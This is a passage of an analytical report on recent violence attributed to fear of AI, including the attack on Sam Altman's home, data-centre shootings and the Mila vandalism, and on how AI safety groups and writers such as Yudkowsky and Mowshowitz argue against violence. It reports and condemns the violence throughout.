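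Investigators also found online writings that they attribute to Moreno-Gama, including a post warning that "the Intelligence race is likely to lead to human extinction". If he wrote it and carried out the attack, his motive was probably an existential-risk grievance, which is based on an expected AI catastrophe rather than on harm already suffered.

Prominent AI researchers and company heads have given warnings similar to the one in that post. The post is good evidence of what worried its author, but it cannot explain why he would attack someone when others with the same worry lobby politicians.

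Moreno-Gama faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a court heard in July that his diagnosis could make him eligible for diversion, in which a mentally ill defendant receives treatment instead of going to trial. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said the defence was not seeking diversion for now. She said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and accused the district attorney of a "false narrative and oversimplification". The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

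Fear of AI could have played a role even if the man was psychotic, because delusions often draw on whatever people around the patient are talking about. If he was sane and reasoned his way from a forecast of extinction to attempted murder, the forecast would be partly responsible, but if he was psychotic, he might have been just as violent over some other fear. Ward has a duty to present her client in the best light, and prosecutors have their own reasons to prefer a simple political motive, so neither account is conclusive.

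Reported threats by Sam Kirchner of Stop AI had already alarmed OpenAI's staff in November 2025. Kirchner's motive is clearer than Moreno-Gama's, but it is much less clear that he meant to attack anyone.

Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two more people over a separate incident in which someone allegedly fired a shot towards Altman's house. Police suspected them of negligent discharge, which means firing a gun recklessly and does not require an intention to hit anyone. The suspected offence does not connect the shot to AI, so counting it as a second anti-AI attack because of its timing would be a guess.

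### Shots and threats over data centres

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, a city-county councillor in Indianapolis, shortly after midnight. Gibson had supported a proposed data centre in his district less than a week earlier. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, investigators reportedly found a note at the house that read "No Data Centers". The organisation stresses that courts had not yet ruled on the allegations in either April case.

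If the shooter also left the note, the motive was opposition to data centres, but the note does not explain that opposition. Gibson's constituents had been protesting about the project's effects on the environment and the neighbourhood. Those are the usual complaints against data centres, and they are not about AI escaping human control. The shooting is therefore strong evidence that opposition to data centres has led to violence, but only weak evidence that concern about AI risk has.

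Other local officials have faced threats. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes officials receiving threats and police arresting residents at public meetings. The arrests should not be counted as violence without further details, because police can remove someone from a meeting for shouting or refusing to sit down. Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026) reports that a township treasurer in Michigan resigned in tears at a public meeting after receiving death threats over a very large data centre. The article claims that the violence is hitting local officials instead of the heads of technology companies, which oversimplifies, given what happened to Altman four months earlier.

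The Soufan Center (2026), an American research organisation that studies security threats, found that most violent rhetoric about data centres threatens the buildings themselves. Local officials are also frequent targets of abuse, partly because the federal government has given little guidance on data centres, which leaves the decisions to towns and counties. Angry residents can easily find out how a councillor voted and probably know where the next meeting is. The centre feared that local elections could become a "pressure cooker" for violence against candidates who supported data centres.

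European protests have sometimes gone beyond peaceful blockades. *Climate Activists Pelt Microsoft Data Center With Balloons Full of Acid* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Extinction Rebellion climate activists threw balloons filled with acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, at the site of a future Microsoft data centre. In the Netherlands, police arrested hundreds of people at another protest against a Microsoft data centre. Officers seized break-in tools and items they suspected protesters had stolen from the construction site, according to *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* (Tom's Hardware). The Stop Dirty Data Centres coalition demanded a halt to the expansion of AI data centres.

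### The vandalism in Montreal

On the night of 15 September 2026, about ten people attacked the offices of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026) reports that they smashed several windows and sprayed graffiti on the building. Police arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby but did not say whether she would face charges.

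Some headlines exaggerated the damage. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) suggests that people went through the building and wrecked it, but the police described broken windows and painted walls. The vandals also left a message, "Burn the Data Centers", which is an incitement to arson and more alarming than the damage.

Wilkins connects the attack to "anxiety over an AI doomsday". That is possible, since several prominent researchers renewed their warnings of extinction that same month, but the slogan would also suit an anarchist or an environmentalist. Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal* reports that an AI summit was just opening in the city, which may also explain the timing, since summits often attract militant protest. Mila would also be an odd choice for people whose main fear was extinction, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one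 of the best-known scientists warning about it. The attackers may not have known this, or may not have cared because Mila also trains many of the people who go on to build AI.

### Attacks in which AI played a smaller part

*Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an analysis for GNET, an academic network that studies extremism, distinguishes two kinds of violent anti-technology extremism. Some extremists aim to destroy industry as a whole or one technology, such as AI. Others belong to an existing movement, such as white supremacy, and add complaints about technology to its main goals.

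A tally of every attacker who had written something hostile about AI would mix people who attacked because of AI with people who had other main motives. A Guardian report summarised by AlterNet includes two cases that illustrate the difference. Italian police arrested someone over a plot inspired by Kaczynski, which sounds like the first kind. In San Diego, people who attacked a mosque had complained about "AI slop", the low-quality AI-generated text and pictures that fill much of the internet, but their choice of a mosque shows that AI was at most a secondary grievance.

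A fire in California in April 2026 shows how easily an attack can be wrongly counted as violence over AI. Federal prosecutors allege that a warehouse worker in Ontario, near Los Angeles, burned down a distribution centre, causing an estimated $500 million in damage. The accused did not mention AI. He complained about pay, allegedly writing to a co-worker that "all you had to do was pay us enough to live". Commentators have nonetheless treated the fire as a preview of violence by workers who lose their jobs to AI, because warehouses are among the workplaces most exposed to automation.

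### The Zizian killings

The Zizians are a small group around a blogger known as Ziz, and people disagree about whether their alleged crimes are examples of violence caused by fear of AI. In the 2010s Ziz was involved in the rationalist community of the San Francisco Bay Area, which tries to improve human reasoning and has long worried about AI. Ziz then fell out with the community's main organisations, including MIRI. In 2019 police arrested Ziz and three others at a protest outside a rationalist event.

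Investigators and reporters have linked the circle to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. The dead include the parents of one member, killed at their home in Pennsylvania; Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California; and David Maland, a Border Patrol agent who died in a shoot-out during a traffic stop in Vermont. The other two were associates of the group. Prosecutors have charged one associate with killing Lind and another with murdering Maland.

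People who connect the killings to AI risk concern point out that the group formed among people who thought AI might soon decide the fate of the world. Ziz went further, insisting that animals' lives were at stake too. The group also borrowed rationalist ideas about decision theory, the study of how to choose well, and concluded that a person should never give in to a threat, whatever the consequences. Believing that everything is at stake and that one must never back down could make a small, isolated group dangerous.

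The choice of victims is the strongest evidence against the view that fear of AI motivated the killings. None of the victims built AI, and killing them could not have delayed its development. Lind had been trying to collect unpaid rent, and he was due to testify against people accused of attacking him in 2022. The circle's strict veganism and long personal feuds also explain its behaviour at least as well as fear of AI does.

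The disagreement is partly about which violence to count. The Zizians are the most serious example of violence by people who came out of the AI safety community's social world. But the question here is whether fear of AI causes violence, so it is better to count only violence meant to stop AI or to punish people for building it. On present evidence, the Zizian killings had neither aim.

### How much has changed since 2025?

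In September 2025, *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI*, from the business security advisory company RANE, cited only sporadic plots and a few minor attacks on AI infrastructure. It predicted that AI would feed existing extremist ideologies and create new ones. Within a year, someone had shot at a councillor's house and someone had firebombed an executive's. The violence has become more serious and has started to affect people as well as property.

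That increase is real, but the numbers are too small to show much about a trend. The Counter Extremism Project warns that the two April attacks do not by themselves amount to a unified movement, and nothing known about the suspects suggests that they had heard of each other. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares the record so far with how earlier terrorist causes emerged. The comparison is useful because many angry campaigns attract a few violent people but never produce a lasting terrorist cause. Such a cause usually emerges only when later attackers see earlier ones as examples to follow.

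The attacks also do not share a single ideology. Before most of them took place, the Soufan Center (2025) predicted that violence against AI would come from a mixture of personal grievances, economic trouble and political beliefs that might not seem to fit together. So far that prediction has been more accurate than any forecast of a new anti-AI movement.

### Do people who fear technology support violence?

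A 2026 study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* found that American adults who are more afraid of technology are also more likely to support political violence. The study, as quoted by GNET, describes this association as "robust", meaning that it holds up when the researchers vary their analysis.

The link between fear of technology and approval of violence can be statistically robust but small. To use invented figures, suppose researchers survey 1,000 people who fear technology and 1,000 who do not, and 100 of the first group and 50 of the second say political violence is sometimes justified. The fearful are twice as likely to approve, and the difference is far too big to be due to chance. But 90 per cent of the fearful still reject violence, so anyone who treated the whole group as dangerous would be wrong about nine people in ten, even if everyone who approved of violence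 were dangerous.

A correlation also doesn't show the cause. Fear of technology might lead people to accept violence, but people who distrust governments and companies might be more likely both to fear new machines and to think voting is useless. In that case, calming their fear would change little. Researchers could learn more by surveying the same people repeatedly to see which attitude changes first, or by randomly assigning participants to read either a warning about AI or something else and comparing the two groups' answers.

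"Technological fear" is also much broader than concern about AI risk. It can include worries about surveillance, unemployment or genetic engineering. People like Yudkowsky and Soares, who welcome nearly all other technology but expect superintelligence to be fatal, might not score highly on it. The study is therefore more relevant to people who share some of Kaczynski's general outlook than to people who signed the statement on extinction.

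Most people who approve of violence also never commit it. After a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024, an Emerson College poll found that 41 per cent of American voters aged 18 to 29 considered the killing at least somewhat acceptable. That represents millions of people, and prosecutors have charged one man with the murder. Respondents risk nothing by answering a poll, and they may be expressing anger at insurers more than a considered view about murder.

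Public approval could still encourage the rare person who is already prepared to act. The warehouse worker accused of the fire in California allegedly compared himself to Thompson's killer and predicted that "a lot of people are going to understand". A single case cannot show that he would have done nothing without that expectation. But it suggests how peaceful people's opinions might affect violence, and a survey that only compares attitudes would not detect this effect.

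### Veilleux-Lepage's theory of grievance

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher at the Royal Military College of Canada, has developed the most detailed account of how AI might motivate violence. He argues that other terrorism researchers have concentrated on how terrorists could use AI and neglected its effects on everyone else. He builds on Lubrano's work but expects the violence to spread beyond the anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists whom Lubrano studied. The writings attributed to Moreno-Gama support this expectation, because they warn about an AI race, a concern that is not typical of any of those groups.

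He sorts the grievances into three domains:

- The economic order covers lost jobs, the concentration of wealth in a few companies, and the electricity and water that data centres take from the places where they stand. He thinks losing a job to a machine can be especially bitter because it also suggests to the worker that the skill was never worth much.
- State and institutional power covers governments that fail to regulate AI, and governments that use it themselves for surveillance, policing or choosing targets in war.
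- The social and personal fabric covers loneliness, online feeds that shape teenagers' identities, and direct injuries, such as suicides and psychotic episodes that relatives or doctors have linked to chatbots.

The three share an "accountability gap", in which AI causes serious harm without anyone having clearly decided to cause it. Suppose a program rejects a disabled man's claim for benefits. The official who sends the letter did not make the decision. The engineers designed the program months earlier and had never heard of him, and the minister approved only the system as a whole. The man has been wronged, but everyone he complains to can truthfully say that someone else was responsible.

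Veilleux-Lepage expects people whose anger has no obvious object to attack whoever or whatever is visible, such as a famous executive, a local politician or a data centre, because research on political violence has found that people need a target they can name. He also expects attackers to move from well-guarded targets to easier ones. Councillors who approve data centres, for example, usually have no bodyguards.

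He adds that a "tempo problem" makes all of this worse. Courts, trade unions and parliaments have helped people get redress for harm from earlier technologies, but they took years or decades. If AI spreads much faster than institutions adapt, people will conclude that lawful complaint doesn't work, and he regards that belief as the most consistent precondition for violence.

The accountability gap, though plausible, fits the two main attacks of 2026 rather poorly, because both targets had a real and well-known part in what their attackers seem to have opposed. Gibson had publicly supported a particular project, and Altman runs the company whose work his attacker presumably feared. An attack by someone like the man who lost his benefits would support the theory better, but there is no clear example yet.

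### The existential-risk grievance

Veilleux-Lepage classes fear of extinction among grievances about state and institutional power but treats it as a special case. People with the other grievances believe that AI has already hurt them or others, while someone who fears extinction is trying to prevent a disaster that has not happened. That motive depends on believing both that the forecast is right and that no lawful means can stop the disaster in time.

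An attacker's motive should affect whom he attacks. Someone who wants revenge may choose a target for what it represents, while someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe would be expected to choose one whose loss would slow AI down. The attack on Altman's home looks confused as an attempt at prevention. A list of executives and investors might suggest a plan to remove important people, but the death of one chief executive would hardly have delayed the technology, because OpenAI has thousands of employees and several strong rivals. Either the attacker had not thought this through or he also wanted to punish someone.

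Veilleux-Lepage also considers AI researchers who come to believe they have helped build something catastrophic. He compares them to Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked American surveillance secrets in 2013 after losing faith in official channels. Snowden hoped publicity would lead to reform, but Veilleux-Lepage argues that a researcher who thought there was no time left for reform might see no point in leaking and turn to sabotage. He admits that no such case exists. Jacob Coxon's case is mild evidence against this prediction, since Coxon thought there was very little time left and still chose to resign and warn the public.

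### Why do so few people act?

The most obvious objection to theories of this kind is that they seem to predict far more violence than has occurred. Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have the anxieties he describes, and that fewer than a handful of alleged attackers had acted on them when he wrote. Five attackers among 100 million worried people would be one in 20 million. If worry about AI made people violent in any straightforward way, there would be many more attacks.

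He replies that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient. He relies on the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam, who compared the path to terrorism to a staircase. Large numbers of people stand on the ground floor, feeling that the world treats them unfairly. Fewer people reach each higher floor, and those who do see fewer alternatives to violence. Only a tiny number reach the top. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko similarly distinguish radical opinions from radical action, and most people who hold such opinions never act on them. On this view, AI gives more people a grievance, but other factors determine which of them become violent.

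The reply removes the contradiction but makes the theory much less informative. If nearly everyone who is anxious about AI is already on the ground floor, knowing who is there does little to help find an attacker. Even a test that wrongly flagged only one peaceful person in a hundred would flag about a million people to find five attackers. The theory also leaves other researchers to explain the climb, which is the most interesting part. In Moreno-Gama's case the missing cause could be psychosis, and in Kirchner's it could be the loss of his place in a group that had given his fear a peaceful outlet.

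An attack over AI requires a grievance about AI almost by definition, but it is also uncertain whether the attacker would have been peaceful without that grievance. Some violent people go through several causes before they settle on one, and for them AI might replace an older reason for violence without increasing the total amount of violence. Veilleux-Lepage presents his theory as a set of categories for later research and does not claim to have tested it, which is fair given how few cases there are.

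### The dispute over blame

People who blame AI risk warnings for violence rely mainly on the Altman case. Veilleux-Lepage gives the most careful version of their argument, although he regards the warnings as legitimate. He says that people who write about AI safety often name the harm, explain how it will happen, identify who is responsible and admit that governments are failing to stop them. A reader who wants to justify violence can accept all of this as written and add only that lawful methods are hopeless and that he must act himself. Veilleux-Lepage compares this with Kaczynski's use of Ellul, except that Ellul had relatively few readers, while AI warnings come from company heads and Senate witnesses.

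But the reader would also have to believe that violence would work, even though stopping one company would leave its rivals free to build a superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares think would be just as deadly. And he would have to set aside the ordinary rule against killing people. Kaczynski took similar steps in going from Ellul's diagnosis to a bombing campaign.

Warnings of extinction are most likely to do harm when they leave no time for peaceful action. A person who expects extinction in two years and a treaty in ten may decide that lobbying is pointless. Stop AI's adviser Remmelt Ellen was therefore sensible to ask people to stop predicting extinction by 2027, though the request does not prove that such predictions caused anything Kirchner did.

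Others put more of the blame on the companies and on governments that do not restrain them. Altman said in July 2025 that some kinds of job would be "totally, totally gone". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs in several professions within one to five years. Veilleux-Lepage thinks such statements make the grievance worse, because the people causing the disruption are announcing it in advance. According to Merchant, OpenAI joined a campaign for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. People who hear that AI is inevitable, and then see companies lobbying against laws that might restrain it, could reasonably conclude that their concerns are being ignored. Lubrano, quoted by AlterNet, says that when authorities do not care enough to regulate, "people affected are going to take action".

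Some historical evidence supports this view. Veilleux-Lepage cites the sociologist Dieter Rucht, whose research on movements against nuclear power found that governments avoided the worst violence when they talked to opponents early and made concessions. In France, police killed one protester and injured more than a hundred at a 1977 demonstration against a reactor, and parts of the mostly peaceful movement then turned to sabotage.

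The recent attacks fit the argument less well. In the slogans and writings reported from the attacks in San Francisco, Indianapolis and Montreal, no one complains of losing a job to AI, so the companies' forecasts of unemployment have not been shown to have contributed. Lawful opposition to data centres often succeeded in 2026, yet local officials still received threats. Defenders of the argument can answer that it depends on whether people believe they have a chance, and that a resident who has just lost a vote may not care about victories in other states. That is a fair answer, but it makes the argument hard to refute, because almost any attacker can be said to have felt ignored.

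The two explanations also overlap more than the people arguing about them suggest. Someone who listened only to the company heads who signed the statement on extinction could learn both that AI might kill everyone and that nobody intends to stop. Determining which message mattered more to Moreno-Gama, or whether either mattered as much as his illness, would require detailed evidence about what he read and how he interpreted it.

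Even if such evidence showed that a warning had contributed to the attack, the person who gave it would not necessarily deserve blame. If a scientist reports that a factory is poisoning a river and an enraged reader burns the factory down, the report was still worth publishing, provided it was accurate and did not encourage arson. The same standard applies to company heads who honestly forecast job losses. Blame is easier to justify when someone exaggerates a danger to win attention, or calls a technology unstoppable while paying lobbyists to oppose efforts to stop it.

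## How have AI safety groups argued against violence?

AI safety groups quickly condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Their best-known writers argue that even someone who expects AI to kill everyone should not turn to violence, because attacking people is wrong, would not stop AI, and would damage the trust an international ban needs, and because a person who acts alone may be mistaken. Critics reply that condemning an attack is not enough while the groups keep warning that AI companies are about to get everyone killed.

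### What the groups did after the attack

The Future of Life Institute published *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) the same day. Anthony Aguirre, its president, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" and said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate about AI.

Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of the attack, had belonged to PauseAI's public forum on the chat platform Discord. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he joined about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group and never attended an event. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator then started deleting his messages, as the group normally does with banned users, but stopped once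 the group realised that investigators might need them.

PauseAI did not say which message led to the warning. Goldman quotes one from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Campaigners write much the same thing before a march or a petition, though it sounds ominous now.

Stop AI said that he joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He stopped posting there after someone told him firmly that it would.

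Each group therefore had one faint warning sign, and the two were unlikely to share what they knew because PauseAI refuses to work with Stop AI. Even together, the signs would have given the police little to act on. KRDO reports that he was much more explicit with the hosts of an AI podcast, telling them about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare.

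### Rules and language

PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* forbids threats, including those made by sharing someone's private information. Penalties range from a quiet reminder to a permanent ban, and the group can refer a case to the authorities. If there is a risk of serious harm, it can also act on a confidential report without the consent of the person who made it. But the code mostly covers how members treat each other, and its rules are undated, so it is not evidence that PauseAI became stricter after April.

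The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, little more than two weeks after hiring him, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Clips had surfaced of him saying on a podcast that the right response to the AI race was to go to the companies' laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the laboratories down.

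Some people in the movement want everyone to choose their words more carefully. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks others who fear extinction to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", even if they believe it, and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves. He thinks they can still say that a superintelligence would kill everyone, because that is a claim about cause and effect and does not accuse anyone of murder.

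One of Mowshowitz's readers objected that the forecast is hard to separate from blame, since courts punish drunk drivers for deaths they did not intend but could have foreseen. The reader has a point, because anyone who believes the forecast will probably also blame the people who ignore it. But Mowshowitz's rule covers only what people say, and they can follow it without giving up any factual claim, since calling an executive a murderer adds no information about AI.

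The essay *You can't trust violence*, whose author had phoned AI companies to warn them about Sam Kirchner, argues that activists should count property destruction as violence. Many people already do, so a movement that smashes windows will look violent to them however it defines the word. Attacks on property can also escalate, and arson can kill people the arsonist never meant to hurt. The essay makes an exception for graffiti.

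### Is violence wrong in itself?

PauseAI calls violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for". Mowshowitz says violence would be immoral even if it were effective, and makes an exception only for a state enforcing its laws.

In an older LessWrong discussion, *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo?*, one participant asked when violence could be acceptable if not to save humanity from extinction. The question deserves an answer because few people are complete pacifists. Most would accept the use of force against an attacker when the danger is immediate, nothing milder would stop it, and the force is proportionate to the threat.

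An attack on an AI executive does not meet those conditions. Altman was not about to kill anyone that night, and people who wanted to stop his company could still vote, publish, sue and lobby. To count as self-defence, the attack would also have had to prevent the catastrophe, which is very doubtful. The argument that violence would not work is therefore partly a moral one. A fire at night also endangers everyone in the house, and Altman has a husband and a small child.

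Another moral argument against violence is that anyone who claims a right to kill because of a forecast must allow others the same right. Some AI enthusiasts believe that slowing AI down will cause millions of deaths by delaying cures. Mowshowitz reports that some of them have threatened AI's critics with violence for that reason. A rule against private violence protects both sides without anyone first having to settle whose forecast is right.

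Mowshowitz's "No exceptions" is too strong as a statement about all of history. Readers reminded him that people have sometimes needed violence to overthrow corrupt governments. But most defenders of such revolts say the rebels had no peaceful way to change their government, and AI's opponents in San Francisco have several.

### Would an attack slow AI down?

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that private violence would achieve nothing, because no single person or company is essential to AI. Yudkowsky writes that if Demis Hassabis decided to close Google DeepMind, which he heads, Google would replace him. If Google itself gave up, its researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed, since Nvidia has more customers than it can supply.

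He contrasts this with campaigns in which a small success does some good. Stopping one coal-fired power station, for example, keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air. But a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so he argues that stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity and would only slightly delay human extinction.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had dismissed delay too quickly. One, defending local political efforts, pointed out that if the leading laboratory closed, the world might gain months in which to pass laws or make AI safer. An attacker could reason in the same way. Another reader suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten people out of the industry. Yudkowsky's comparison with a parent who kills puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer does not address either argument, because Altman has some influence on how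 fast AI develops, while puppies have nothing to do with cancer.

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that attacks on individuals would push talent and money towards places with better security. Safety advocates can compete with companies in an argument, but in a physical fight they would face police forces and intelligence agencies and quickly lose. Fear might also drive away the most cautious researchers first and leave the work to people who worry less.

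Past campaigns support the argument that violence does not stop technology. Researchers in Mexico continued working on nanotechnology after the ITS bombings. *Are you saying we should panic?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of the Unabomber, who "did not succeed in reversing the industrialization of society".

Yudkowsky also says that statistics show that nonviolent movements are more successful, especially in countries with working police forces. Members of Stop AI used to cite *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a well-known book by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. But as *You can't trust violence* acknowledges, their research covers campaigns for independence or regime change, and a campaign to regulate one industry may work differently.

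In the LessWrong discussion of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, one commenter summarised a 2021 analysis by Orazani and colleagues, which combined experiments where people read news articles about violent or nonviolent protests and then reported how favourably they viewed the protesters' cause. Reading about nonviolent protest raised support by a quarter of a standard deviation, so the average reader would be more favourable than about 60 per cent of the comparison group. Reading about violent protest lowered support by 0.04 of a standard deviation, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

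These results suggest that violence wins no sympathy, but they do not support Mowshowitz's claim that "Nothing hurts your cause more". Another commenter pointed out that a measure of sympathy would also miss intimidation, since a violent group might get its way by frightening people who dislike it. The commenter who summarised the research put the chance that violent protest does not work at 80 per cent, which seems reasonable for protests in general. The case against violence is stronger for AI because the people and companies involved are easy to replace.

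### Trust and international agreements

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty as their main remedy, and violence would make one harder to negotiate. *You can't trust violence* warns that attacks would help critics discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. Attacks could also lead officials to treat a political dispute over AI as a security threat, a shift known as securitisation. The author expects this to make public oversight and international cooperation much harder.

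If people began setting fire to data centres, the owners would stop publishing their locations, and governments might classify them. But inspectors cannot enforce a limit on computing power unless they know where the chips are. If someone attacked a laboratory in China, Chinese officials might suspect American intelligence and refuse to admit foreign inspectors. Employees with doubts about their company's work would also be less willing to talk to activists if colleagues had received threats.

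Violence would put other safeguards at risk even if, as an attacker might argue, governments will never agree to a treaty. Tracking chips and warning other countries of large training runs also depend on cooperation, and these measures may be the only protection left if the treaty fails.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even a thoughtful person can be wrong about whether AI will kill everyone, whether an attack would help and whether peaceful methods have failed. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why such mistakes become more dangerous as more people are able to act. They call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everyone, and each member has to judge whether the action would do good.

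Suppose 100 people are considering an act that would in fact be harmful. They judge carefully and independently, and each has only a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the act would be good. The chance that all 100 get it right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one of them gets it wrong and acts is about 63 per cent. With 1,000 people, it is almost certain that at least one will act. To bring the risk down to 1 per cent in a group of 100, each person could have no more than about a one in 10,000 chance of making the mistake.

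The other 99 people cannot correct the error by holding back, because one attacker is enough. The person who acts is likely to be the one who has most overestimated the benefits. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the object is worth.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg conclude that people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone than their own judgement suggests. Such people could discuss the question with the others, accept what a majority would decide, or ask why nobody else with the same information has acted. Any of these would give someone considering an attack on an AI company a clear reason not to go ahead. Many people have studied the danger for years and are just as afraid of it, and almost all of them think violence would make things worse.

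The 63 per cent figure depends on people making mistakes independently. Members of the same forum read the same articles and may share the same errors, which makes it less likely that only one of them will be wrong. It also makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. Concern about the curse could also discourage useful acts, such as Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic. But a killing is irreversible, unlike a mistaken warning, which other people can check and reject.

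The same arithmetic applies to AI companies. If ten companies each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system was safe, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them would build it. This is a good argument for a treaty, which would stop any one company from deciding for everyone. People who accept that argument cannot consistently claim a right to decide for everyone themselves.

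### The dispute over air strikes

Critics often say that Yudkowsky has called for violence himself. In a 2023 *TIME* article, he proposed a worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI systems and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's later draft treaty also allows military force as a last resort.

In his 2026 essay, he explains what he meant with the example of North Korea. If it stole chips and built a secret data centre, he writes, the United States and China should tell it to shut the centre down, and destroy the centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. He believes North Korea has about 50 nuclear bombs but doubts it would use them in response. He would accept that risk because he thinks the alternative endangers all life on Earth.

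Yudkowsky complains that opponents have invented quotations in which he wants to bomb or "nuke" data centres. In *TIME* he did propose bombing them, but only as a way for governments to enforce the ban. The charge about nuclear weapons also has some basis, because he once described a future in which the United States and China agreed by treaty to use nuclear weapons, as a commenter on LessWrong pointed out. Yudkowsky has withdrawn that remark and apologised.

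Eliezer Yudkowsky admits that laws depend on force. Someone who refuses to pay tax, ignores the fine and then escapes from jail may eventually be shot, but anyone can avoid this by paying the tax. In a well-run country, he argues, violence comes from a few known sources whose rules people can learn, so it is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". The victim of a stranger with a firebomb has no such rules to follow, and so can't know how to stay safe. Yudkowsky defended his bluntness in 2023 by citing George Orwell, who thought vague language helped brutal policies win support, according to *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*.

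Several readers of the 2026 essay thought this distinction was inadequate. One argued that belonging to a state does not make force legitimate. In the English Civil War, Parliament justified fighting Charles I by appealing to rules that the king had broken. A Russian reader wrote that some governments make laws that everyone breaks so that they can punish anyone they like. Yudkowsky can accept most of this, because he was describing a country that works well. But then a government's force is justified only if its rules are fair and predictable.

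The distinction is weakest in international affairs, where he most needs it, because a treaty normally binds only the countries that join it. If a strike on North Korea killed engineers, they might have broken no law that applied to them and might never have heard the warning. For them, the strike would be much more like war than policing. When Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 because it feared Iraq would build a bomb, the United Nations Security Council condemned the attack.

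The better precedent for Yudkowsky's proposed AI treaty is the system of treaties and inspections that has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a world dictatorship. It suggests that an AI treaty might rarely require force. Critics can reasonably call his proposal dangerous because it allows air strikes, but they can't reasonably call it incitement to terrorism, because it does not permit private citizens to attack anyone.

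### What if violence worked?

Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* describes a journalist asking Yudkowsky why he does not attack data centres himself. Yudkowsky asked in reply whether a headline saying he had done so would convince the journalist that AI had been stopped. The article argues that this is not the same as saying that violence is wrong. If Yudkowsky objects only because an attack would fail, he would have no objection to one that would succeed.

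The complaint is fair about the weakness of relying on practical arguments alone, because a follower who disagrees with Yudkowsky about violence's odds of success would have no reason to refrain from it.

Mowshowitz considers this perhaps the worst argument critics make. He says people focus on whether violence works because that is less obvious, while nearly everyone already agrees that it is immoral. He also thinks it absurd to demand that people condemn an act in every imaginable situation before believing that they condemn it in this one.

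Yudkowsky has denied that he would approve of terrorism if it worked. When people on Twitter asked, he referred them to his old essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. In it, he argues that evolution has made people good at deceiving themselves about their motives, so someone who concludes that a terrible act would serve the greater good should distrust that conclusion, however convincing it seems. On this view, people should not act on their own calculations even when those favour an attack, which makes his rejection of violence much less conditional.

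The choice of argument also depends on the audience. Someone already planning an attack has probably dismissed the moral objection and may listen only to a practical argument, but that argument can alarm everyone else. One LessWrong commenter observed that a long discussion of whether terrorism works sounds like the reasoning of someone who could be talked into terrorism. The groups can avoid this by saying first that violence is wrong and then that it would also fail, as Mowshowitz does.

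Other opponents say that people who expect extinction but reject violence must be cowards or must not believe what they say. Yudkowsky replies that people who feared nuclear war after 1945 worked for agreements to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and did not attack uranium mine owners to prove their sincerity. He also argues that opponents taunt his side because they expect violence to damage it. That may be true of some opponents, but many people on the internet taunt others for fun.

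Such taunts could be dangerous. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion quotes a line that the criminal complaint attributes to Moreno-Gama: "I must lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". If he wrote it, he had accepted the idea that a believer has to prove his sincerity through violence, though the line would not show that he got this idea from the people who taunt AI safety advocates.

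### Have the groups done enough?

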